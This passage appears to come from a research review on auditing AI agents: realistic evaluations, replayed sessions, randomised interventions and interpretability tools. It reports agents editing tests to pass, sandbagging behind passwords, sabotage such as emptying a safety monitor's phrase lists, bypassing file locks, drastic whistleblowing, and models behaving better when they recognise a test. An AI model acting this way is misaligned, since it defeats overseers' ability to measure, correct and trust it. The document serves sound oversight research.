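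Real materials can't make an implausible situation look normal. In a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with the materials. A more detailed and realistic scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also treated real conversations as suspicious if they contained harmful requests. So part of the problem is that the behaviour auditors want to study appears in situations that are rare in ordinary use.

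### Realism changes what the audit finds

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, ran the audited model inside real agent software, such as Claude Code, so that it received the same instructions, tool definitions and automatic reminders as it would in deployment. In coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The win rate never rose above 3% for the four other models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model judged its own audits, so the newer ones may just be better at spotting tests.

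In their second method, the auditing model drafts several versions of each message or tool result during the episode, and a copy of the audited model criticises them and picks the one that looks most like real use. Across a broad set of scenarios, the win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The audits also drifted from their assigned scenarios, especially with GPT-5.5, which mentioned the purpose of the audit in only about 9% of its criticisms.

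These more realistic audits found more concerning behaviour in the two Claude models and in Gemini 3.5 Flash, but less in GPT-5.5. The researchers attributed the difference to the situations in the audits. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 often faced documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had nobody to turn to, and it responded with drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, so it raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, had refused openly harmful requests in the original audits but went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work in the realistic ones.

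A more realistic audit can therefore give a different result even if the agent never suspects a test in either version, because realism changes the starting conditions as well as the agent's suspicions. To isolate the effect of suspicion, an auditor would have to keep the task and its temptations the same.

Ahlqvist and colleagues kept the task the same in a smaller experiment that tested how realistic the simulated environment was. They began each audit with the first message from one of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared the audit with the rest of that session. With either method alone, the win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. So these models could usually identify the simulation even when it began with a real request for ordinary work.

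### Starting from recorded work

Using recordings of real use solves much of this problem, because nobody has to invent the situation. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the developer takes past conversations, deletes the old model's last response and has the new model write a new one. The starting conditions here include a transcript, which is the broadest sense of the term.

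When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, the model labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. It correctly labelled almost 100% of traditional tests, including SWE-bench, the source of many ImpossibleBench tasks. The low rate on simulated conversations is more informative because the model could recognise other tests.

The company used the method to predict how often its models would show 20 kinds of undesired behaviour after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Few current start-only methods let auditors check predictions this way, because the check requires measuring the same behaviour again in real use.

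Coding agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. OpenAI used a language model to imitate the tools for 120,000 recorded sessions of its own employees. It gave the model the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to other services. The simulated sessions fooled a judge 49.5% of the time with this help and 11.6% without it. The higher rate is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

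If the invented coding agent ran 120,000 ordinary sessions, it would edit the tests in about 36 of them. Replaying recorded sessions wouldn't necessarily give the same number, because the recorded failures are real but come from the older model. If the new agent fails five times in half as many sessions as the old one, and is just as likely to edit its tests when it does, replay would give twice the true rate.

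Replays also miss the rarest behaviours. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial tests for those cases. Past conversations can't show how people will use abilities that only the new model has, either.

Outside auditors rarely have access to a developer's recordings, so OpenAI repeated its predictions with 100,000 chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat. The predictions were still accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 messages from one that occurs once in 100,000.

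## Experiments that intervene during the episode

Replaying recorded work can show how often an agent misbehaves, but not which event in a session caused the misbehavior. Suppose a coding agent edits its tests after five failures, a harsh message from its user and a hint in a log file. Any of the three could be the cause. To find out, an auditor has to change one of them during the episode and keep the others the same.

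### Randomising at every decision

The obvious experiment randomises whole episodes. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an agent is easier to talk into editing its tests after many failures than after one. In half of the episodes, the agent receives a message after every failure urging it to edit the tests. In the other half, it receives a neutral note instead. The difference between the halves measures the combined effect of all the messages, but the auditor can't tell from the data how much each message contributed.

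Looking only at episodes that reach a fifth failure doesn't help, because the earlier messages affect which episodes get that far. As on the impossible tasks, the episodes most prone to cheating end early, so the agent would seem harder to persuade after repeated failures even if the failures had no effect on it.

In one batch of episodes, the auditor could instead send the message only after the fifth failure, and in another batch never send it. That comparison is fair, but each moment of interest needs its own batch, and episodes that end before that moment contribute nothing.

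Sawarni and colleagues randomise at every decision point, a design health researchers call a micro-randomised trial. After each failure, a coin toss decides whether the agent gets the message or the neutral note, regardless of what happened before. Among episodes that reach a fifth failure, those that then get the message therefore have the same mix of histories as those that get the note. Any difference in how the two groups end must come from the message or from chance.

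They call this difference the blip:

b(h) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | h_t = h]

The history just before the coin toss is h. Y(1) is the outcome if the agent gets the message now, and Y(0) is the outcome if it gets the neutral note. The outcome is 1 if the agent violates a rule by the end of the episode and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging b(h) over a group of histories, such as all fifth failures, gives the effect for that group. If the coin is fair, the auditor can estimate this effect as the difference between the group's violation rates with the message and with the neutral note. Sawarni and colleagues reduce the noise in this estimate by also predicting each episode's outcome from its history, and their estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

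The blip also depends on what happens after the toss. In the simplest version, the later tosses continue as before, and the estimate needs no assumptions about how the agent works. An auditor might instead want the effect of a single message with none after it, or of a rule such as "send the message whenever most tests pass". Few episodes match such a plan. For example, when four more failures follow the first, only one episode in 16 gets a neutral note after all four. The researchers therefore use a model of how the effect varies with features of the history, and these estimates are reliable only if that model is right.

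They checked the approach on τ-bench Retail, a simulated customer-service job, where the intervention was a second model reviewing the agent's next action before it took effect. They estimated the benefit of nine reviewing rules from 2,280 randomised episodes, and also ran each rule directly in 456 episodes. For eight of the nine rules, the direct estimate fell inside the 95% interval calculated from the randomised episodes.

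Since a script can toss the coins and deliver the notes, an auditor with start-only access could run the whole experiment.

### Urging a coding agent to edit its tests

The coding experiment used 103 problems from ImpossibleBench. The agent, Qwen3.5 Flash, attempted each one six times with its original tests and six times with contradictory ones, yielding 1,218 usable episodes. Its instructions prohibited test edits, allowed it to report contradictory tests, and stated that later notes couldn't override the rules. Some of the urging messages simply told the agent that it could change the tests. A second copy of the model wrote the others during the episode, after reading the agent's code and test results. An episode counted as a violation if the agent edited a test or passed the contradictory tests.

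| Situation when the message arrives | Rise in violations (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failure | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Under half of the tests pass | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% of the tests pass, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The intervals for the first and fifth failures overlap. If the two estimates were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The evidence that the message works better when most tests pass is stronger, since those intervals don't quite overlap. However, the researchers compared several groupings and didn't adjust the intervals for that.

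The coin tosses show that the message caused the rise in each row, but not why the rise differs between rows. An agent that passes at least 80% of the tests and still fails is probably often working on a task with contradictory tests, where it passes every test except the one that nobody can pass honestly. The message may have a larger effect in these cases because cheating is the only way to pass, not because the agent is close to finishing.

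The rise in the effect from the first failure to the fifth has a similar problem. Suppose an agent never passes honestly, never edits its tests unless urged, and can't be persuaded on half of its tasks. On the other half, each message has a 50% chance of making it edit the tests, which ends the episode. If a coin toss decided whether to send a message after each failure, the measured effect would be about 8 points after the first failure and 12 after the fifth, although every message is equally persuasive. The effect is smaller after the first failure because an agent that misses that message has four more chances to receive one, while no messages follow the fifth failure, so withholding the first message often doesn't change how the episode ends.

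Qwen3.5 Flash is also a small model, and it ran with its reasoning switched off. Sawarni and colleagues want to repeat the work with frontier agents, which might show smaller effects or a different pattern.

The method also lets auditors learn only about moments that agents reach often, so an auditor interested in fifth failures still has to choose tasks where such failures are common.

### An auditing model that improvises

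In Petri, a language model chooses the interventions, whereas randomisation tests one that somebody has already thought of. In the first version, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short description of what to investigate, called a seed instruction, and the auditing model turns it into a plan. The auditing model can set the target's instructions, write messages, invent tools, make up tool results, prefill the target's replies, and roll back or end the conversation. It chooses each action after reading what the target has just done. A judge model then scores the finished transcript.

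Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Average scores for misaligned behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from about 0.15 to about 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, and GPT-5 scored only slightly higher. Sonnet 4.5's low score is hard to interpret because the model tended to speculate about whether it was being tested.

These scores don't measure how often a model misbehaves in use, partly because rollback is a form of search. If a target has a 5% chance of misbehaving on each attempt, and the auditor rolls back after every refusal, making up to ten attempts in all, the misbehaviour will appear in 40% of audits. The scores also depend on how many of the seed instructions could lead to the behaviour, a number that Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) calls largely arbitrary. Comparing models on the same seeds is more useful.

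In the first run, some models also tried to report wrongdoing by their employers. The target had a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and the documents contained evidence of misconduct. The researchers then removed one element of the scenario at a time. Removing the instructions that gave the model freedom to act on its own generally reduced these attempts the most. Some models tried to report conduct that was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Live auditing found this behaviour, but an auditor could set in advance all the factors that explained it: the instructions, the seriousness of the wrongdoing and whether the leadership was involved.

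Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks each of the auditing model's moves before the target sees it and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. Together with rewritten seeds, this reduced the rate at which Claude models said they suspected a test by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but this doesn't show that they behaved better, because the rewritten scenarios put the opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation, among routine material, and some targets missed them.

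In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, rollback is on by default but prefill is off because many frontier models no longer allow it, according to the documentation. Without prefill, the auditor can't write an action into the target's history and can only roll back repeatedly until the target takes that action itself.

It is less clear how much an auditor gains by improvising. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) points out that test conversations written in advance don't adapt to the model under test, which is a reason to expect some gain. Anthropic's announcements of Petri don't compare live audits with the same scenarios fixed beforehand. An auditor could make part of that comparison by running the same seeds with and without rollback.

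### When a teammate's cheat is accepted

A study of agents working in teams gives a rough comparison between live events and planted ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents ImpossibleBench problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Every agent's instructions prohibited cheating on the tests and told it to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Each agent could also open a file listing its teammates' submissions from the previous round and whether the system had accepted them.

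In one experiment, the teammates were other agents working at the same time. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In later experiments, Vaid wrote one of these cheats into the file before the agent began. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 81 of 84 agents (96%) cheated.

So the exposure could have been part of the starting conditions, and in most of the experiments it was. A planted file worked about as well as live teammates. The comparison isn't exact, because the live teams worked on a somewhat different set of problems. Cheats may have appeared mainly on problems that lent themselves to cheating.

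Live teams are more informative about how often such an exposure arises. In the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work, 33% of agents in teams cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to a starting condition, a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents did so without it. Even in the largest experiment, in which cheating spread through networks of 256 agents, Vaid set up the network with one planted cheater and did not intervene once it was running.

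Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. These results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

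Seeing an accepted cheat can also affect an agent's later work. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, 70% of those that had seen one cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An auditor who starts every test in a new session would miss most of this effect unless the starting conditions include the earlier conversation.

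### Replaying an episode with one item changed

Vaid's experiments compare groups of agents. The most direct way to learn how one item affected a single episode is to restore the episode to the point just before the agent read the item, change the item, and run the episode again from there.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, did this on a large scale with a small model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, kept everything before it exactly as logged, and reran the rest. They made 23,322 such comparisons, starting from 1,000 questions.

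In one example, an agent had to find which party the sixth governor of Hawaii belonged to. An early passage gave the governor's name but not the party, so a model that saw only the question and that passage couldn't answer. The agent used the name in its next search, which led it to the party. Across all the documents, the effect of deleting a document had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how much that document helped a model that read it on its own. An auditor who shows a coding agent only a suspicious log file may therefore learn little about how the file affects the agent in the middle of a task.

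The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than expected from the number of comparisons. Only 3.3% of the documents helped the isolated reader at all, which leaves little variation to correlate. However, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues got a similar result with search-engine relevance scores, which do vary.

It is also unclear how many of the individual effects are real. The average effect of deleting a document was close to zero, and if anything the agent did slightly better without it. Almost any change can alter the course of a long search, and some runs differ even when nothing has changed. To limit this, the researchers made the model always pick its most likely next word, but they acknowledge that this doesn't make a model perfectly repeatable. An auditor should therefore also rerun the episode from the saved point with nothing changed, to measure how much the outcome varies.

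When an agent's choices vary randomly between runs, rerunning each version once proves very little. Suppose the invented coding agent edits its tests in 30% of runs restarted from its fifth failure, and a harsh message raises this to 45%. The auditor would need about 160 runs with the message and 160 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Histories the agent would not have written

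The main objection to intervening is that the auditor may create a history that never occurs in practice, so the behaviour that follows may never occur either. The risk depends on what the auditor changes. After a rollback, the agent still makes all its own choices. Deleting a document or adding a message changes only what the agent reads, and users may create the same situation themselves. The risk is probably highest with prefill and replaced actions, because they add words or actions to the agent's history that it might not have produced itself.

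In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for the reasoning that models write before they act. They took reasoning that ended in a decision to blackmail someone and added a sentence that might prevent that decision, such as one expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Some of these sentences were handwritten, and others came from other models or from a different run of the same model. For comparison, the researchers also had the model rewrite its reasoning from the same point many times and kept the versions in which it expressed the same idea on its own.

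The inserted sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. The models' own sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. About a quarter of the inserted sentences had no visible effect on the reasoning around them, compared with 11% of the models' own.

Vaid found a similar difference. Agents copied other agents' cheats in 48 of 84 cases, but the experimenter's cheats in only 11 of 84. In both studies, the artificial material led to an underestimate of the effect of real material, whereas the objection predicts an overestimate.

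Part of the difference may come from content, though. A sentence that a model writes mid-reasoning can refer to the people and plans it has just described, while a handwritten one is more general. Neither study fully separates the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of how well it fits.

The resampling that Macar and colleagues used is a good alternative to prefill if the auditor has enough compute and the agent sometimes writes the required sentence on its own.

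### Whether the model notices

A model might also detect that it didn't write part of its own history. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven rewordings. Then they inserted text favouring the other answer in the model's reasoning, at the beginning of its reply, or as a complete earlier reply.

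When asked afterwards whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 34%, 35% and 9% of these insertions respectively as foreign, and it never disowned text it had written. With inserted reasoning, it returned to its usual answer 49% of the time. In about half of those cases it didn't identify the text as foreign, so an insertion can fail to change the model's answer even when the model doesn't report noticing it.

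These figures depend heavily on what the model is asked. With the strongest prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 95% of the inserted reasoning. The detection test in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) also warns the model of a 50% chance that researchers wrote the beginning of its reply. When Wang and colleagues just asked models to continue an altered conversation, almost none mentioned the alteration, and the only exceptions were Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

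The researchers also tested models on 500 invented transcripts of agents in the middle of serious misconduct, such as copying out their own weights or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript near the end and let the model continue. GPT-5.2 avoided further misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with about 58% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. Models pointed out what had gone wrong much less often. Opus 4.5 did so in about 48% of cases, and most others in fewer than 10%.

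If a model stops because it can tell that the earlier actions weren't its own, the test doesn't show that it would stop after real misconduct. When asked, Opus 4.5 said that 88% of these transcripts weren't its own. But the researchers had no transcripts of Opus 4.5 misbehaving of its own accord, so they couldn't check whether it would say the same about those.

Other results suggest that disowning a transcript often has little to do with recognising its author. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful coding sessions. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful sessions. On chat transcripts, hidden formatting tags that the testing software accidentally added shifted Opus 4.5's answers by 24 percentage points.

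Models can also reject inserted text without recognising that it was inserted. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted reasoning in 87% of cases, but its accuracy at detecting insertions was only 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. It usually treated the inserted position as its own mistake or blamed the question. The good results on the misconduct transcripts could therefore reflect a real reluctance to continue, but it isn't possible to tell from the study how much of the results this reluctance explains.

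Auditors can make inserted text harder to detect by imitating the target's style. When the researchers used five of Opus 4.5's answers as examples for writing their insertions, the model's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%.

Auditors can also reduce the problem by inserting no misconduct. Lim and Neo did this in audits that continued real coding sessions. A different model took over each session, and the auditing model gave it an opportunity to overstep. In one scenario, the agent's password for publishing code no longer worked, but a colleague's was in a nearby file. In another, the agent needed to change a file that was locked. In a third, the user only asked questions, and the agent overstepped if it changed anything.

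In 900 of these audits, no model said it was in a test, and in five the model expressed uncertainty about whether it was. This rate was no higher than in real sessions, where one in 100 did. The scan looked only for suspicion of a test, so it did not check whether the models recognised that the earlier work was someone else's. All of the earlier work came from Claude Code sessions, while the audited models were Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra.

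Even so, the audits found differences between models that are hard to attribute to an odd history. Three models took over the same sessions. After the researchers added an explicit rule against bypassing file protections, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped bypassing them entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. Users also create such histories when they switch models partway through a session, so this behaviour could easily occur outside an audit.

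## Experiments that read or change the model's internals

Suppose two coding agents edit their tests after five failures. One wrongly believes it has permission, while the other knows it doesn't. Their episodes can look identical, and asking the agents won't reveal the difference if the second one lies. But their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, may differ. Anthropic reports evidence of this kind in the system card, or safety report, it published with Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and its internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

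### Five tools and what they are for

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from the model's activations. An auditor records the activations on examples with and without the property, such as false and true statements, and finds the direction that best separates the two groups. If a coding agent reports that all its tests pass, a probe can give evidence of whether the model represents that report as false.

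Auditors can use a sparse autoencoder to find things that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. The autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. If a feature for unreviewed code became active just before an agent edited its tests, the auditor would have a new trigger to investigate.

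Neither tool shows that a representation affects what the model does. Activation steering tests this by changing the activations while the model runs:

a′ = a + αv

Here a is the original activation, v is a direction and α is the strength of the change. Researchers often compute v by subtracting the activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set. A negative α suppresses whatever v represents.

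Auditors can look for abilities that a model isn't showing by adding noise to its weights or training it further. Random changes to a model's weights usually make it worse at a task. If they make it better, they may have disrupted something that was holding its performance down. With further training, the auditor gives the model a few correct solutions to learn from and tests it again. A few solutions can hardly teach a model chemistry, so a large jump in its chemistry score suggests that it already had the ability.

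### Finding behaviour that someone has planted

Researchers can test these tools by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But a single exercise with four teams can't show how much each kind of access contributed, because the teams' skill also matters and they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

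Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the same audit with different tools. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced four versions of each behaviour.

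The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and set its system prompt. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each tool, or 896 audits per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, with generated openings | 58.0% |
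| Having the target write the user's message, with generated openings | 53.2% |
| Prefill, with generated openings | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with the auditing agent's own openings | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. In each, a helper model writes many different openings and the target continues them, so on the broadest reading of "starting conditions", these tools set nothing else. Ordinary chat interfaces often don't allow this. The same methods didn't help when the auditing agent had to write its own openings, partly because it used them too little. In two thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it.

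The gains came mainly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Text completion with generated openings succeeded in more than 80% of audits of these models, probably because it resembles their training. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

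Tools that use internals clearly helped in only one of the four groups, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. In that group, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. In the two groups with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points.

In some cases, reading the model's internals gave the agent useful clues. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which picked out features related to AI governance. The agent found it in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It did slightly better using prefill with generated openings, finding it in 15.

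Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped find this. But when the target had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditing agent then tested how the target treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. Having the target write the user's messages is a promising way to find triggers, because the auditor doesn't have to guess them.

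A third planted behaviour resembles the running example. When a programming problem was impossible, the model wrote code that returned the expected test answers and presented it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditing agent asked generic coding questions instead of testing for the behaviour. A more capable agent might have used the same lead better.

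All 56 targets in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms about models without one. An auditing agent that suspected every model would not be penalised.

### An auditing game with innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by UK AISI that did measure false alarms. Sandbagging means concealing one's true abilities. One team built five models, two of which performed below their ability on certain tests unless the input contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

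A second team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. To win, they had to estimate the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and 50% or less for each innocent model. The table shows their estimates.

| Model | What it did | Without training access | With training access |
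|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly suspected all three innocent models. In the second phase, when they had training access, they classified two correctly and wrongly suspected two of the innocent models. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their estimates to meet the thresholds for winning.

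Cedar had learned to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, padded with layers that did nothing. After the first phase, the auditors suspected Yew and recommended deploying only Cedar. Mahran proved that auditors can't detect an exact imitation of a weaker model from behaviour alone. The proof doesn't strictly apply here because Cedar's imitation was imperfect, but the imitation was good enough to fool these auditors.

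The results of prompting also misled the auditors. They expected a helpful prompt to raise a sandbagging model's score more than an innocent model's, but innocent models often improved just as much, even when the prompt was irrelevant.

In one case, however, prompts gave better evidence than training. Prompts raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by 8 points, so the auditors estimated a 75% chance that it was sandbagging on them. In the second phase they trained Oak on other kinds of task, saw no improvement in hacking, and lowered their estimate to 45%. They ran out of time to train it on a hacking task. When the researchers did so after the game, its score rose by about 35 points.

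Oak's password was the indentation of its tool descriptions. It sandbagged when they were indented by the usual four spaces and scored 13 points higher when they were indented by two. An auditor with start-only access could have unlocked Oak by changing the indentation, but had no reason to try.

Behavioural methods had also done fairly well in an earlier trial game with simpler models. The auditors caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other after trying prompts, and accused none of the three innocent models.

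### Signals from inside the sandbaggers

The probes had pointed to the right answer about Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on the results. The auditors had trained the probes on true and false statements that came after an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's deception scores were higher than the weaker model's on many tests. After the game, the researchers confirmed that the scores fell when they gave Cedar its password.

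The auditors' caution was reasonable. Double negatives set off the probes in Baobab, which was innocent, and the auditors couldn't separate this effect from real signs of deception. In Oak, the probe scores didn't rise even when the auditors told the model to sandbag. They also couldn't measure the error rates that Srivastava's formula requires, because they had no examples on which they could be sure each model was performing honestly.

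Taylor and colleagues tried noise and sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers. To test noise, they divided a model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where it didn't, but the two groups overlapped too much to classify a single case reliably. Taking the best of several noisy runs also tends to raise the ratio by chance.

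The sparse autoencoders found features related to errors and hedging in both sandbaggers. But in the original Llama 3.3 70B, which wasn't sandbagging, the most active feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, although the model didn't refuse anything. An auditor who saw that feature in an unfamiliar model could easily have raised another false alarm.

Training worked best. After training on a single correct solution from the same test, both sandbaggers showed their full ability. But Baobab also gained 10 points on a hard science test, and the weaker reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training to remove possible sandbagging, but are less confident in using it to detect sandbagging. For tic-tac-toe, even a large gain was weak evidence of sandbagging, because the opponent always played the same way and a model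 could win by copying the moves in the example.

This method is better for finding hidden abilities than for measuring misbehaviour. Training a coding agent on an honest solution could show that it can solve a task honestly, but not how often it would have edited the tests instead.

### Saboteurs that didn't hide

Auditors did much better with models that did little to hide what they were doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two innocent versions. Anthropic's internal version of Petri audited all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who normally audits new Claude models then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

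He classified all five correctly. He gave each saboteur more than a 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company and each innocent model less than 50%. In one transcript, the agent had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the monitor's lists of deceptive and self-preserving phrases, which stopped the crashes but also stopped the monitor from detecting anything.

On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual transcripts were usually right, but averaging hid the clearest cases. For example, if ten of 2,100 transcripts score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.04. The innocent models also behaved erratically, which made small differences harder to see. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the automated auditor had rated as bizarre.

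In the audit, Petri reacted to the target during the episode and could prefill its replies. The auditors could also read the models' private reasoning, in which some of the saboteurs stated their goal. Treutlein and colleagues think prefill and private reasoning probably weren't essential, since the researcher also found openly destructive actions by all three saboteurs. The successful audit didn't depend on reading the models' activations.

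He missed one piece of evidence that a start-only experiment could have produced. One of the saboteurs, given the words "The next time I'm deployed," outside the assistant's role, continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

The result is weak evidence about models that conceal their aims. When the training examples were created, the saboteurs were instructed not to mention sabotage outside their private reasoning, and two of the three learned from examples meant to be subtle. But none of them learned to evade an audit, and all three sometimes did things that were clearly deliberate. A model would be much harder to catch if it only wrote slightly worse code, because no single transcript would prove sabotage, or if it behaved well whenever it suspected a test. The saboteurs were also easier to find because they sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic.

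### Suppressing the recognition of a test

An auditor with internal access can try to stop a model from recognising a test. The auditor finds a direction in the activations that represents being tested, suppresses it, and runs the model again from the same starting conditions. If the model behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

Anthropic has done this for several models. When steered, Claude Opus 4.6 became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse, while other evaluations changed little, according to its system card, which the commentator thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model might help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Or it might recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, in which case the steering would have removed a safeguard that also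 works in real use.

Claude Mythos Preview gave similar results. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of its system card, reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being evaluated made it cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

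The effect is sometimes larger. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing awareness raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8%. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppressing it increased deception more sharply than in any earlier Claude model. An auditor who finds a small effect in one model therefore can't assume it will be small in the next.

A small effect can also mean that the suppression didn't work. Thezvi points out that steering Opus 4.6 reduced how often it said it suspected a test, but had much less effect on unspoken suspicion. The agent in the earlier example has a true test-editing rate of 20%, but a measured rate of 1% because it recognises 95% of tests. If steering reduces recognition to 50%, the measured rate rises to 10%, still half the true rate. If steering only stops the agent from mentioning its suspicion, the measured rate stays at 1%, and the auditor may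 wrongly conclude that recognition made no difference.

Reading the activations doesn't establish how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour either. Anthropic's investigators found signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 had recognised a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that these figures give little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

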